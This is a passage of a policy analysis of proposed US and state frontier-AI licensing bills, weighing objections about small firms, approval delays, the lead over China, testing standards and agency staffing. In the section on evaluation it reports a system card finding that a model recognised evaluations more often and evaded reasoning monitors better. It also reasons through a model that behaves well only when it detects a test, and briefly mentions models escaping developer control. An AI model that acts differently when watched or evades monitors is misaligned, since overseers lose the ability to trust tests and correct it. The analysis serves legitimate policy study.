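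Losing access would be worse for small firms. When the government held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026, only the organizations it had approved could use the model. An ordinary license review might treat customers more equally, because nobody gets the model until the agency approves it. But the 2024 Act ties each deployment permit to a specific set of users, so a laboratory in a hurry could apply for its largest customers first and its small ones later. A sponsor could prevent this by requiring permits to describe users by type, such as "business customers", rather than by name. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 had a further safeguard, requiring developers that sell access to publish a uniform price schedule.

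A start-up that can't get the newest model still has alternatives. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months. For most products a four-month lag is a nuisance, but it could ruin a company whose competitors had early access.

### New laboratories at the frontier

A newcomer that wants to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic has to train a frontier model, so no threshold based on cost or compute can exempt it without also exempting its rivals. The objection that licensing creates a barrier to entry therefore still applies to such a company, even under a narrow bill.

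Application fees and paperwork are a minor part of the problem. If each of the 2024 Act's four permits cost $400,000, the amount assumed for Alder, the total would be 1.6 percent of a $100 million training run. Uncertainty matters more, because the newcomer's investors would have to commit money to a data center before knowing whether the agency would allow the company to train, keep or release anything. An established laboratory faces the same uncertainty but has income from its existing models in the meantime.

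The 2024 Act also puts new companies at a disadvantage because the agency scores an applicant's reputation as well as its plans, and a new company has no record of safe releases. A sponsor could forbid the agency from counting a lack of history against an applicant, and could let applicants get a preliminary ruling on their safety plans before they buy hardware. These changes would help, but an incumbent that had been through the process several times would still know better what the agency wanted.

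### What the state bills showed

Three state measures in California and New York have already prompted debate over thresholds close to those in the federal bills. None required a license, but they show how far narrow drafting goes toward satisfying critics.

The claim that licensing hurts start-ups was already common when SB 1047 reached the California State Assembly. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection denied in its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), that the bill would create a licensing regime or "exorbitant costs for startups seeking to train large models". The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill.

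The committee was right about models trained from scratch, because a company that spends over $100 million on one training run is not a typical start-up. The rule on fine-tuning protected start-ups less well. In June it had no minimum cost, and the new state office could have changed the threshold number of operations from 2027, so a start-up planning its products could not have known whether it would stay exempt. By August the bill included a $10 million minimum, which solved this problem.

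Newsom's veto message that September raised almost the opposite concern, that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. He also worried about holding back innovation, but his main complaint about the threshold was that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models.

Legislators tried again in 2025 with SB 53. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recommended a revenue floor of $100 million to avoid burdening smaller start-ups, and the final bill raised it to $500 million. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations but fall below the revenue floor still have to report serious incidents and publish a short report on each new model. The model report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and a developer that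 already publishes these in its own documentation does not have to write a separate report.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 53* (2025) lists many other concessions. Legislators dropped mandatory audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to change who was covered.

The Chamber of Commerce and TechNet softened their positions to "oppose unless amended", while Chamber of Progress remained opposed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, praised its exemptions for smaller companies and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The libertarian Reason Foundation also preferred SB 53 to SB 1047 in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

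The companies and trade groups that changed their positions were probably responding more to the lighter duties than to the narrower coverage, because coverage changed much less. Both bills used 10^26 operations as a threshold and added a financial test that few companies could meet. SB 1047 would have required safeguards and a shutdown capability before training, and forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, whereas SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Sponsors of a federal license with the same coverage as SB 53 could not expect the same welcome from industry.

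The remaining critics also objected to the small-firm exemption. In a joint letter, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that SB 53 "should focus on model risk, not developer size" and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers can build powerful models. They said they had taken the same position on SB 1047. The argument has merit on safety grounds, and a well-designed risk test would also exempt most start-ups. But legislators who exempt small firms to answer the claim that licensing hurts them should expect industry groups to object to the exemption.

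New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, tries to close the distillation gap. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, it covers models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, as well as models distilled from them. Small companies can afford distillation, so a federal sponsor who copies this rule should set a minimum cost below which distilled models are exempt.

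### Verdict for each bill

For bills that don't require a license, the verdict applies to the duties they impose instead.

| Bill | Verdict | Reason | Change that would alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Act | Survives, though the fast track and fee waivers reduce it for listed uses | Over 100 developers in the medium tier, many of whose models would probably need permits | Raise the line to 10^26, add a cost floor and retire old benchmarks |
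| Responsible AI Act | Answered for small firms; survives for new frontier laboratories | About five developers spend $1 billion on training | Protect applicants without a track record |
| S. 5616 | Answered today, but only reduced by 2030 | 5 to 12 developers now, with no spending floor as training gets cheaper | Add a cost floor |
| S. 2938 | Answered today, but only reduced by 2030 | The same threshold, with a minimum fine of $1 million a day for anyone it later catches | Add a cost floor and scale fines to revenue |
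| FRONTIER Act | Reduced | Light duties in the lowest tier, but companies that adapt a model can't be sure they are exempt | Count only the developer's own training, above a cost floor |
| Anthropic's draft | Answered, if it keeps the thresholds in the company's June framework | Those thresholds require more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year | Drop the financial thresholds |
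| SB 1047, August 2024 text | Answered | Floors of $100 million for training and $10 million for fine-tuning | Remove the fine-tuning floor |
| SB 53 | Answered | Developers below $500 million in revenue owe only a short report and incident notices | Apply the full duties to every frontier developer |
| RAISE Act | Answered for newly trained models; uncertain for distilled ones | A $100 million floor, plus a separate rule for distillation | Give distilled models a clear cost floor |

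## How long approval would take: testing the claims about delay and China

Companies usually object to delay without estimating its length, as Altman did when he complained of a "long process" at the 2025 Senate hearing. Dean Ball argued in 2026, after the government had restricted GPT-5.6, that laboratories earn back the cost of training a frontier model in its first few months of general release, so every week of delay threatens their business. According to SmarterX, which produces a podcast on AI, Ball accepts that the catastrophic risks are real. His main worry was that nobody knew what a laboratory had to do to get its model approved.

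The 2024 Act's fast track covers narrow tools, so it does nothing for the companies with the most to lose, the frontier laboratories that sell general-purpose models. These laboratories used to release new models about twice a year, but R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median time between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026. With a 60-day review, a laboratory would often finish its next model before officials had ruled on the last one.

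### Anthropic's 2026 releases under each clock

Anthropic launched models on 12 dates between February and November 2026, according to its *Release notes* (2026) and its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The median interval between launches was 21 days. Six of the launches improved on the best model Anthropic offered the general public, and the median interval between those six was 69 days.

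The table assumes that each model was ready for review on the day Anthropic launched it, and that officials used all the time the bill allows. It does not account for the 18 days in June when federal controls kept Fable 5 off the market.

| Model | Actual launch | 2024 Act, one 60-day review | 2024 Act, application returned once | S. 5616 with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 5 | April 6 | June 19 | May 6 |
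| Sonnet 4.6 | February 17 | April 18 | July 1 | May 18 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16 | June 15 | August 28 | July 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28 | July 27 | October 9 | August 26 |
| Fable 5 | June 9 | August 8 | October 21 | September 7 |
| Sonnet 5 | June 30 | August 29 | November 11 | September 28 |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | September 22 | December 5 | October 22 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | October 31 | January 13 | November 30 |
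| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | November 21 | February 3 | December 21 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | November 27 | February 9 | December 27 |
| Haiku 5.5 | October 7 | December 6 | February 18 | January 5 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 9 | January 8 | March 23 | February 7 |

The 60-day column assumes that the laboratory already holds its hardware permit, applied for the training permit while preparing the data, and applied during training for permission to keep the weights. Only the deployment review has to wait for the final version.

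If a review delays every launch by the same 60 days, Anthropic would still launch 12 models a year. Each would stay on sale about as long as before, because its successor would be late too. This weakens Ball's argument, since most of the revenue would be delayed rather than lost. A company that spent $1 billion on training and pays 10 percent a year for its capital would lose about $16 million by waiting 60 days. Customers would always get models two months later than they could have, which would harm them but not threaten the business. Ball's argument is stronger if a rival can sell without waiting, or if nobody knows when the wait will end.

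Returning an application for revision could more than double the delay. If officials asked for revisions on day 60, the laboratory took two weeks to make them, and the panel then used another 60 days, the wait would be 134 days. Mowshowitz mentions no rule on whether the 60-day clock would restart.

If the laboratory had applied for its training, weights and deployment permits one after another, the three reviews would have taken 180 days, and Fable 5 would have reached the public on December 6 instead of June 9. No sensible laboratory would choose this, because after training it would have to wait for permission to possess the weights. But officials could impose part of this sequence under the Act by refusing to consider an application until they had decided the previous one.

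As written, S. 5616 would not change any of the 12 launch dates. The last column applies only if the Secretary of Commerce adds a rule requiring 90 days' notice.

### What counts as a substantial change

If every launch in the table required training, weights and deployment permits, Anthropic would file 36 applications in the year. The actual number would depend on how officials interpreted "substantial change". Judging by their names, six of the launches were updates to existing lines (Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Sonnet 4.6, and Fable 5.1 and 5.2). If updates needed no new permits, applications would fall to 18 and those six models would launch on time.

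Version names are a poor guide to risk, however. Fable 5.2 sounds like a minor update, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model's score on a test of paid remote work rose from 17.9 to 41.3 percent. On a cybersecurity test, the less restricted Mythos went from 61.7 to 76.3 percent. A licensing law that treated this release as a minor change would miss much of what it was meant to catch. Companies also choose their own version numbers, and would soon label every new model an update to avoid review.

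Some changes should not have to wait. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had found, and a 60-day review would have left customers with the weaker safeguard during that time. A sponsor could allow such repairs immediately and require the developer to report them afterward. Updates that relax a safeguard are harder to classify. Anthropic also adjusted Fable 5's biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests, and officials might reasonably want to check that such a change doesn't also let dangerous requests through.

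The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the 60-day case.

| Assumption | Average delay per launch |
|---|---|
| S. 5616 as written | 0 days |
| Updates need no new permits | 30 days |
| Review starts 30 days before the planned launch | 30 days |
| One 60-day deployment review for every launch | 60 days |
| S. 5616 with a 90-day notice rule | 90 days |
| Every application returned once | 134 days |
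| Three permits in sequence | 180 days |

The order of the permits matters most among the points that a bill can settle in its text, because it determines whether approval takes 60 or 180 days. Starting the review early also helps. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 before its launch, and officials could have been testing at the same time. A license review would add no delay if it took no longer than the 30 days allowed for the voluntary federal review and ran alongside a month of the developer's own tests.

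Every figure for the 2024 Act also depends on the agency meeting its deadline. If the agency misses it, the delay appears to have no upper limit.

### Deadlines in other industries

Since 1962, American law has given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 180 days to decide on a drug application, unless the company agrees to more time. For decades the agency routinely took far longer. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and in return the agency committed to faster reviews. The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The agency now aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting the application for review, or within six months for priority drugs.

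The time limit in the statute was therefore a poor guide to how long approval would take. In 1993, approval of a typical drug took about four and a half times as long as the law allowed. If an AI agency exceeded a 60-day limit by the same factor, approval would take about nine months.

The history also suggests that fees can speed up approval. Drug companies now pay more than $4 million for a full application. Mowshowitz wrote that any AI permit fee large enough to matter would be outrageous, but a frontier laboratory might happily pay that much to launch a month earlier. The 2024 Act provides for fees but doesn't link them to faster decisions.

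The comparison with drug approval fails in two ways. Drug reviewers study the results of human trials that took years, while many tests of an AI model take hours or days, so an AI review could be much shorter. But delay does more damage in AI. A drug's maker can absorb a year's wait because a patented drug may sell for a decade or more without direct competition, whereas a frontier model is several generations old a year after its launch.

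Nuclear power is a more discouraging example. NuScale, an American reactor company, submitted a design for a small reactor at the end of 2016. Congress had set no deadline, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission planned to complete its technical review within 42 months of accepting the application and finished roughly on schedule, in August 2020. It did not issue the formal rule certifying the design until early 2023. By the time the rule took effect, NuScale had applied for approval of a more powerful version, which the commission approved in 2025.

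A reactor runs for decades at a fixed site, and a serious accident can contaminate the land around it, so we can't use the six years of review to estimate how long an AI license would take. But in AI licensing too, a deadline for one step doesn't limit the steps after it, and a slow process can approve a product after its maker has moved on to a newer one. The 2024 Act has the first problem, since its 60-day deadline covers the panel's decision but not a later appeal.

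For frontier laboratories, the delay objection therefore survives against the 2024 Act. It also survives against the Responsible AI Act, which has no announced deadline. It fails against the other federal texts, provided that S. 5616 gains no waiting period and S. 2938 requires only enrollment in its testing program.

### How much of the lead over China a delay would use up

Estimates of the American lead vary widely, partly because some are in months and others in test scores. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months, and cited American export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

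Test scores make the race look closer. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a 2.7 percent gap between the two countries' best models, citing Stanford University's yearly AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. These percentages don't convert into time, because two models can score nearly the same on a test that is easy for both and still be many months apart on harder work.

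Even estimates of China's lag in months depend on the method. Performance rises in jumps as laboratories release new models, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that comparing it with the next American model above it gives an estimate that is too low, while using the next one below gives an estimate that is too high. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

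The next table compares each delay with three estimates of the lead.

| Delay | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 49% | 28% | 22% |
| 90 days | 74% | 42% | 33% |
| 134 days | 110% | 63% | 49% |
| 180 days | 148% | 85% | 66% |

Epoch AI's capability index gives similar results. Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, or 2.3 points in 60 days and 3.5 in 90. By the same measure, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026. That comparison is not between countries, but if the Chinese gap is about as large, the progress lost in a 60-day delay would equal a little over a quarter of it. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap corresponds to nearly seven months, but Epoch AI measured the lag between open and closed models as four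 months, which is a good reason not to rely on any single estimate.

A 60-day delay would narrow the lead in what customers can buy but would not eliminate it on any of these estimates. A 134-day delay could eliminate it if the lead is only four months.

Delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow the research behind it. S. 5616 defines deployment as providing access "outside the custody of the developer", so a laboratory could use an unreleased model for its own work throughout a review. Anthropic reported that its engineers used Fable 5.2 before its release to finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. The 2024 Act is less clear, because the laboratory's own engineers might count as users under a deployment permit. A sponsor who wants to protect the American lead should expressly allow internal use. The safety risk is that the most capable model would be in use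 before anyone outside the laboratory had approved it, and in the meantime someone could steal it or it could escape its developer's control.

A 60-day hold on an American release may also slow some Chinese competitors, because they can't distill a model that is not yet public. The size of this effect depends on how much they rely on distillation.

A license would be most damaging if it bound American companies but not their foreign rivals. In principle, S. 5616 binds both, because it covers any model above its threshold that is "accessible to users in the United States" and defines a developer without regard to nationality. A Chinese company offering such a model to Americans would have to test it and notify the Commerce Department, just as Anthropic would.

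Enforcement would be harder, because Commerce could not easily collect a fine or secure a prison sentence against a company with no staff or property in the United States. The bill also defines deployment as an action by the developer, so an American cloud company that only hosted a banned Chinese model would probably not be breaking the law. A sponsor could close this gap by extending the ban to anyone who knowingly offers a prohibited model to American customers. The 2024 Act goes further by making it a misdemeanor to use a frontier model without a permit, which could expose customers to prosecution.

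Neither bill can require a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia to wait for an American review, so Chinese companies could win customers there. Under S. 5616, an American laboratory might be able to avoid this by launching abroad first, since the bill doesn't cover a model until people in the United States can use it, but Americans would then get the model later than customers abroad.

One criterion in the 2024 Act threatens foreign sales more than the 60-day clock does. Officials would score a deployment application partly on the developer's plan to prevent use of the model in places without adequate AI safety laws. Mowshowitz objected that a company with adequate precautions should be able to have users anywhere. If officials applied the criterion strictly, American companies could lose whole markets for good. The complaint would then be justified, but a sponsor could delete the criterion and keep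 the licensing requirement.

On this evidence, the China objection is weaker against a bill that holds each release for 60 days, allows internal use and covers foreign models. It survives if the agency misses its deadlines or often returns applications for revision. It has little force against S. 5616 as written, because American developers would not have to wait.

### Four ways to shorten the wait

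Under approval on silence, a developer could release its model if officials missed the deadline. This would limit the delay to 60 days and put pressure on the agency to keep up. But an overworked office could end up approving a dangerous model that no one had examined.

Under a 1938 American statute, a new drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA acted. In September 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still doing so when evidence emerged in late 1961 that the drug caused severe birth defects. Congress ended automatic approval the following year. Such a rule can let an unsafe product through, and it is also easy to evade, since any official who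 needs more time can find something missing from an application. A bill's sponsor could limit both problems by allowing only one request for further information and by denying automatic approval to models that score above a set level on tests for weapons or hacking.

One permit could cover a model and its later updates, so Fable 5.2 would have launched on November 9, as it did. The Federal Aviation Administration similarly lets manufacturers add a new version of an aircraft to an existing certificate. In 2017, it approved Boeing's 737 MAX as an amendment to a 1967 certificate. The MAX's flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

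Several small updates to an AI model can add up to a large change, so a family permit should set a ceiling on dangerous abilities and require every update to be measured against the version officials originally approved, not the most recent one. If the ceiling had been ten points above Mythos 5.1's score on the cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 would have exceeded it by almost five points and needed a full review.

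Officials could examine saved versions of a model during training, together with the developer's security and testing plans, and leave only a short final check. If that check took two weeks, Fable 5.2 would have launched on November 23. Officials could check the saved versions against the forecasts of a model's abilities that the 2024 Act already requires from training applicants.

Reviewers would be judging an unfinished product, though. Late training can add abilities, and developers often complete safeguards last. A final check short enough to satisfy developers might miss a problem that appeared in the last month. Officials who have worked with a development team for half a year may also find it harder to reject its product.

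Under a staged release, a developer could give the model to a small group of vetted customers while officials finish their review. Laboratories already do this for their own reasons. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the model went first to customers in OpenAI's Daybreak program, with wider access to follow. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to organizations that pass its checks for work in cybersecurity or the life sciences. Early customers bring in some revenue and can find problems that laboratory tests miss.

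The 2024 Act would discourage this practice by tying each deployment permit to a specific set of users. A laboratory that started with 20 customers and then opened its model to the public might need two 60-day reviews. Mowshowitz suggested letting applicants choose between a broad permit and a narrow one with looser standards, such as a permit for research. A sponsor could add that the narrow permit becomes broad on a fixed date unless officials object, though this would bring back the risks of treating silence as approval.

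Vetting reduces the risk of misuse but does not remove it, because a trusted customer can have a dishonest employee or weak security. The method also works only if the developer can withdraw access when the first users find something dangerous. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot do this once someone has downloaded them.

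## Whether anyone can judge the applications: testing the claims about standards and expertise

Every deadline in these bills depends on reviewers being able to tell an acceptable model from a dangerous one. Critics of licensing doubt both that anyone knows what makes a frontier model safe enough and that the government could apply such a standard. Congress could fix a staff shortage with more funding, including for better pay, but funding the agency would not supply a standard that researchers have not yet worked out.

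### What tests can establish

If a model breaks into a well-defended practice server during a test, it has that ability. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because another team might get the model to succeed with better instructions, more computing time or extra software tools. A licensing agency wants to know the most a model can do, but testing gives only a minimum.

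For weapons, evaluators try to measure uplift, the extra help a model gives someone compared with what that person could do without it. The most direct method is a controlled trial in which one group of novices uses the model, another uses only ordinary sources, and experts compare how far each group gets. Nobody can let the volunteers make a real pathogen, so they work on harmless substitutes or written plans, and the evaluators have to guess how well the results carry over. Official methods are still at the drafting stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comment on a draft on November 24. ("SI", for super intelligence, is President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

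Evaluators estimate how often a model fails by running many tests and counting the failures. If the model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, they can say with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, a model that handles 100 million requests a day would fail on 100,000 of them. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure, which is feasible for short automated tests but not for tasks that take a day each or need an expert to grade them.

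The formula also assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in real use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This matters even if a model doesn't intend to deceive anyone, since it may have learned to be more careful when a request looks like a test. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and recognizes 90 percent of them. Only 300 of the 3,000 clean tests then measure its ordinary behavior, and the failure rate could be as high as one in 100. In practice, evaluators also don't know what share of the tests a model recognizes.

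Officials can therefore justify a refusal more easily than an approval. If a model helps testers plan an attack, officials have a reason to stop its release. Passing the tests is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, and a license might lead customers to think the government knows more than it does. This favors bills that require the government to show danger over bills that require the developer to show safety, at least if the aim is a decision that the evidence can support. Someone who thinks releasing a dangerous model is far worse than blocking a safe one could accept the same facts and still put the burden on the developer.

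### The standard in each bill

| Text | What someone has to decide | Who decides | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Act | Whether the applicant's plans and reputation score well enough, and whether the system is "robustly aligned" | Three officials | The passing score |
| Responsible AI Act | Whether the safeguards against catastrophe are sufficient | A private auditor, then a federal office | How much is sufficient |
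| S. 5616 | Whether the developer has sufficiently reduced chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks | The under secretary | The scoring rubrics, due within a year |
| FRONTIER Act | Whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | A licensed verifier | How to measure either side |

The 2024 Act depends most on things that tests can't show. To demonstrate robust alignment, an applicant needs evidence of how its model behaves when nobody is testing it. Plans are easier to score, but a high score may show only that the applicant writes good plans. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 revision gives the judgment to an auditor, but this doesn't make it any easier.

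S. 5616 comes closest to a usable standard, since it limits the inquiry to five kinds of risk and requires officials to write standard rubrics and send them to Congress. Its weakness is that it measures any increase in risk against what a person could do without access to "a covered frontier artificial intelligence model", which seems to mean any such model, including those already on sale. A new model that was no more dangerous than its competitors could then look like a large increase in risk.

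FRONTIER has the opposite problem. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a model's help with weapons counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available", so a developer could argue that a rival's model already provides the same help. Suppose a novice would succeed at a dangerous task 2 percent of the time without any frontier model, and each of five successive models adds two percentage points. The fifth model shows an increase of ten points under S. 5616, but its developer could claim an increase of two under FRONTIER, as could the developer of each earlier model. A sponsor of either bill could require evaluators to report both figures.

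FRONTIER's weighing of benefits against risk is clear in principle, but a verifier would struggle to apply it. Suppose a model brings $20 billion a year in benefits and might contribute to an attack that kills 100,000 people. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $13 million, which puts the cost of the attack at $1.3 trillion. If the chance of an attack is 1 percent a year, the expected annual loss is $13 billion and the model passes, but at 2 percent the loss is $26 billion and it fails. No current test can distinguish between those two probabilities, and experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten.

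Read literally, the definition also lets a developer ignore cheap precautions. If the chance of an attack is 1 percent, the model passes even if a $50 million safeguard would halve the danger. Requiring developers to adopt any safeguard that costs much less than the harm it prevents would fix this. In any case, FRONTIER's verifiers cannot block a release.

### Why narrow coverage doesn't help

The government already approves AI products that have a well-defined task. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on approval regulation for frontier AI, notes that by May 2024 the FDA had authorized more than 800 medical devices that use AI. A system that looks for tumors in scans has one task, and reviewers can count its mistakes on scans with known diagnoses.

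A narrow bill exempts products with a fixed list of uses but still covers general-purpose models. It also exempts models well behind the frontier, although reviewers have the most evidence about these because the public has already used similar or stronger ones for months. The models still covered have the newest abilities and the shortest record, and they are probably the best at recognizing tests. Narrow drafting answers much of the objection about small firms and lets reviewers spend far more time on each model, but it leaves the objection about standards almost as strong as before.

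In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying medicine's "approval regulation", in which the government requires experiments and bases its permission on the results, would suit frontier AI badly. Part of the difficulty is that a drug is a fixed compound with a stated dose and purpose, whereas a model's abilities change when a customer connects it to new software or a laboratory lets it work longer on each question. Approving the model alone may therefore give little assurance about the system that people end up using.

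Still, regulators have often started work before their standards were settled. Congress told the FDA in 1962 to demand "substantial evidence" that drugs work, but the agency's regulations did not define an adequate trial until 1970. Drug reviewers could build on the controlled trial, which was already an accepted method, but there is no equally accepted way to show that a model will behave well outside a test.

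The standards objection therefore survives against the 2024 Act and the Responsible AI Act. It is weaker against S. 5616, because officials would need to find a specific danger, using written rubrics. It has little bearing on S. 2938, which has no pass mark.

### How much work the agency would have

Anthropic launched 12 models in 2026. If each of the five leading developers matched that, an agency would have to review 60 launches a year. If each instead launched one model every 49 days, the industry median cited earlier, the total would be about 37.

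With 60 launches a year and 60-day reviews, about ten reviews would be in progress at any time. If each review needed eight specialists, the agency would need 80. They would cost $32 million a year, assuming $400,000 each for pay, benefits and overhead. If each launch needed separate permits for training, weights and deployment under the 2024 Act, the agency would receive 180 applications a year. The Act's medium tier would add training plans from more than 100 developers.

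The next table shows how many specialists each budget could pay for at the same rate, with nothing left over for equipment.

| Budget | Amount | Specialists it could pay |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million a year | 25 |
| House committee bill for CAISI | $20 million a year | 50 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year | 200 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million a year | 250 |
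| S. 5616 | $50 million in total | 125 for one year, or 25 for five |

CAISI's current budget would cover less than a third of the specialists in this example, even if the center did nothing else. The British figure comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's.

People disagree about how much Congress should provide. Jay Obernolte, who wrote the House committee bill, called his own figure of $20 million "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment and acknowledged that nobody could yet know the right amount. The Cato Institute thought $100 million would cover CAISI's forecast costs under the Great American AI Act, an early draft of FRONTIER, with "a generous margin for error". Under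 that draft, CAISI would have tested models and overseen private verifiers, but not decided license applications. The Center for AI Policy published a cost estimate with its 2025 revision, though that design's cost depends on how much of the auditors' work the federal office repeats.

Money should be the easier part of the problem. $32 million spread over 60 launches comes to about $533,000 each. That is a small fee for a company that has spent hundreds of millions on training, and much less than drug companies pay the FDA for a full application.

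### Finding the people

Hiring qualified evaluators is harder. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined what it would take to carry out each provision of OpenAI's blueprint. She argued that running evaluations uses far less computing power than training, so the main expenses are experts, whom the laboratories also want, and secure facilities for classified work. Few people outside the laboratories have the necessary experience, so an agency would have to recruit former employees of the companies it judges. Because these recruits may want to return, Khan called for recusal rules and a waiting period before they do.

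S. 5616 deals with pay better than most of the bills. It would let the office hire 50 people outside the civil service rules and pay them more than the normal federal scale allows, and it would require the under secretary to employ experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. If those 50 and eight employees on loan from other agencies all worked on reviews, and the office opened a 90-day review of each of 60 launches, each review would have about four people. But the office may choose which models to review. If it picked one in four, it could assign about 16 people to each.

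The FRONTIER Act gives its new office far more work than it provides resources for. *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the post of under secretary in a single line of its definitions, with no budget and no special hiring powers. The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules on developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers and what counts as a substantial change to a model. The Great American AI Act had included $100 million a year for three years and the power to pay technical experts above the usual pay scale. Restoring those clauses would answer most of this complaint.

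CAISI's recent record is mixed. It finished testing GPT-5.6 during the model's 13-day limited release, so a small office can examine one model quickly, at least when the developer keeps its own experts on hand to help. But ABC News reported in November that the center, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent head. The administration hired a director in April and removed them within days, and the next director resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its test reports, so outsiders can't easily judge the quality of its work.

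The objection that the government lacks the capacity to judge applications is currently correct. It survives against the 2024 Act, which would need the most staff, and against FRONTIER until Congress funds the office. It is weaker against S. 5616, which would let officials concentrate on a few models. Unlike the standards objection, it would mostly disappear if Congress allowed competitive pay and spent what is a modest amount for the federal government, although hiring would still take time.

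### Licensing what officials can check

A sponsor could avoid the hardest judgments by basing the license on process and security. Officials would check whether the laboratory protects its model's weights from theft, ran the required tests, gave evaluators enough time and access, and can shut the model down. They can answer these questions with evidence, and computer security experts already know how to test defenses. S. 5616 contains much of what such a license would need, since it would set security and testing standards for developers and let officials verify that they follow the security rules.

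This approach makes the license easier to administer but less ambitious, because a laboratory could meet every condition and still release a dangerous model. It would help most against theft and careless testing, and least against dangers that nobody thought to test for. A sponsor could add a few limits on measurable abilities. For example, an agency might refuse to approve a model that completes a specified attack on a practice network, unless the developer shows that its safeguards block the same attack. That rule uses tests to show that an ability exists, which is what they do best.

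### Auditors whom developers pay

CAIP chose private auditors for its 2025 revision partly to rely less on bureaucracy. Green-Lowe argued that outside evaluators have little bargaining power because companies don't have to hire them. Many companies let evaluators see only a preview version of the model, and the work is often rushed. If the law required an audit and a federal office could block a release after a poor one, companies would have a strong reason to give auditors the time and access they need.

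However, Khan found no real pool of firms qualified to audit frontier AI, so the law would create demand that few firms could meet. She also questioned the need for such a pool, since governments usually turn to private assessors when they have too many assessments to handle. With about five frontier laboratories, federal employees could do the work, which might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. By the estimate above, that would take about 80 specialists. Private firms would become more useful if developers had to submit every new version.

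The larger problem is who pays the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observed that safety claims about AI still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside firms they choose. A bill that covers only a few companies makes this worse, because each auditor would depend on very few clients. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one, but if three auditors divided five laboratories among them, an auditor with two clients would lose about half its income by offending either.

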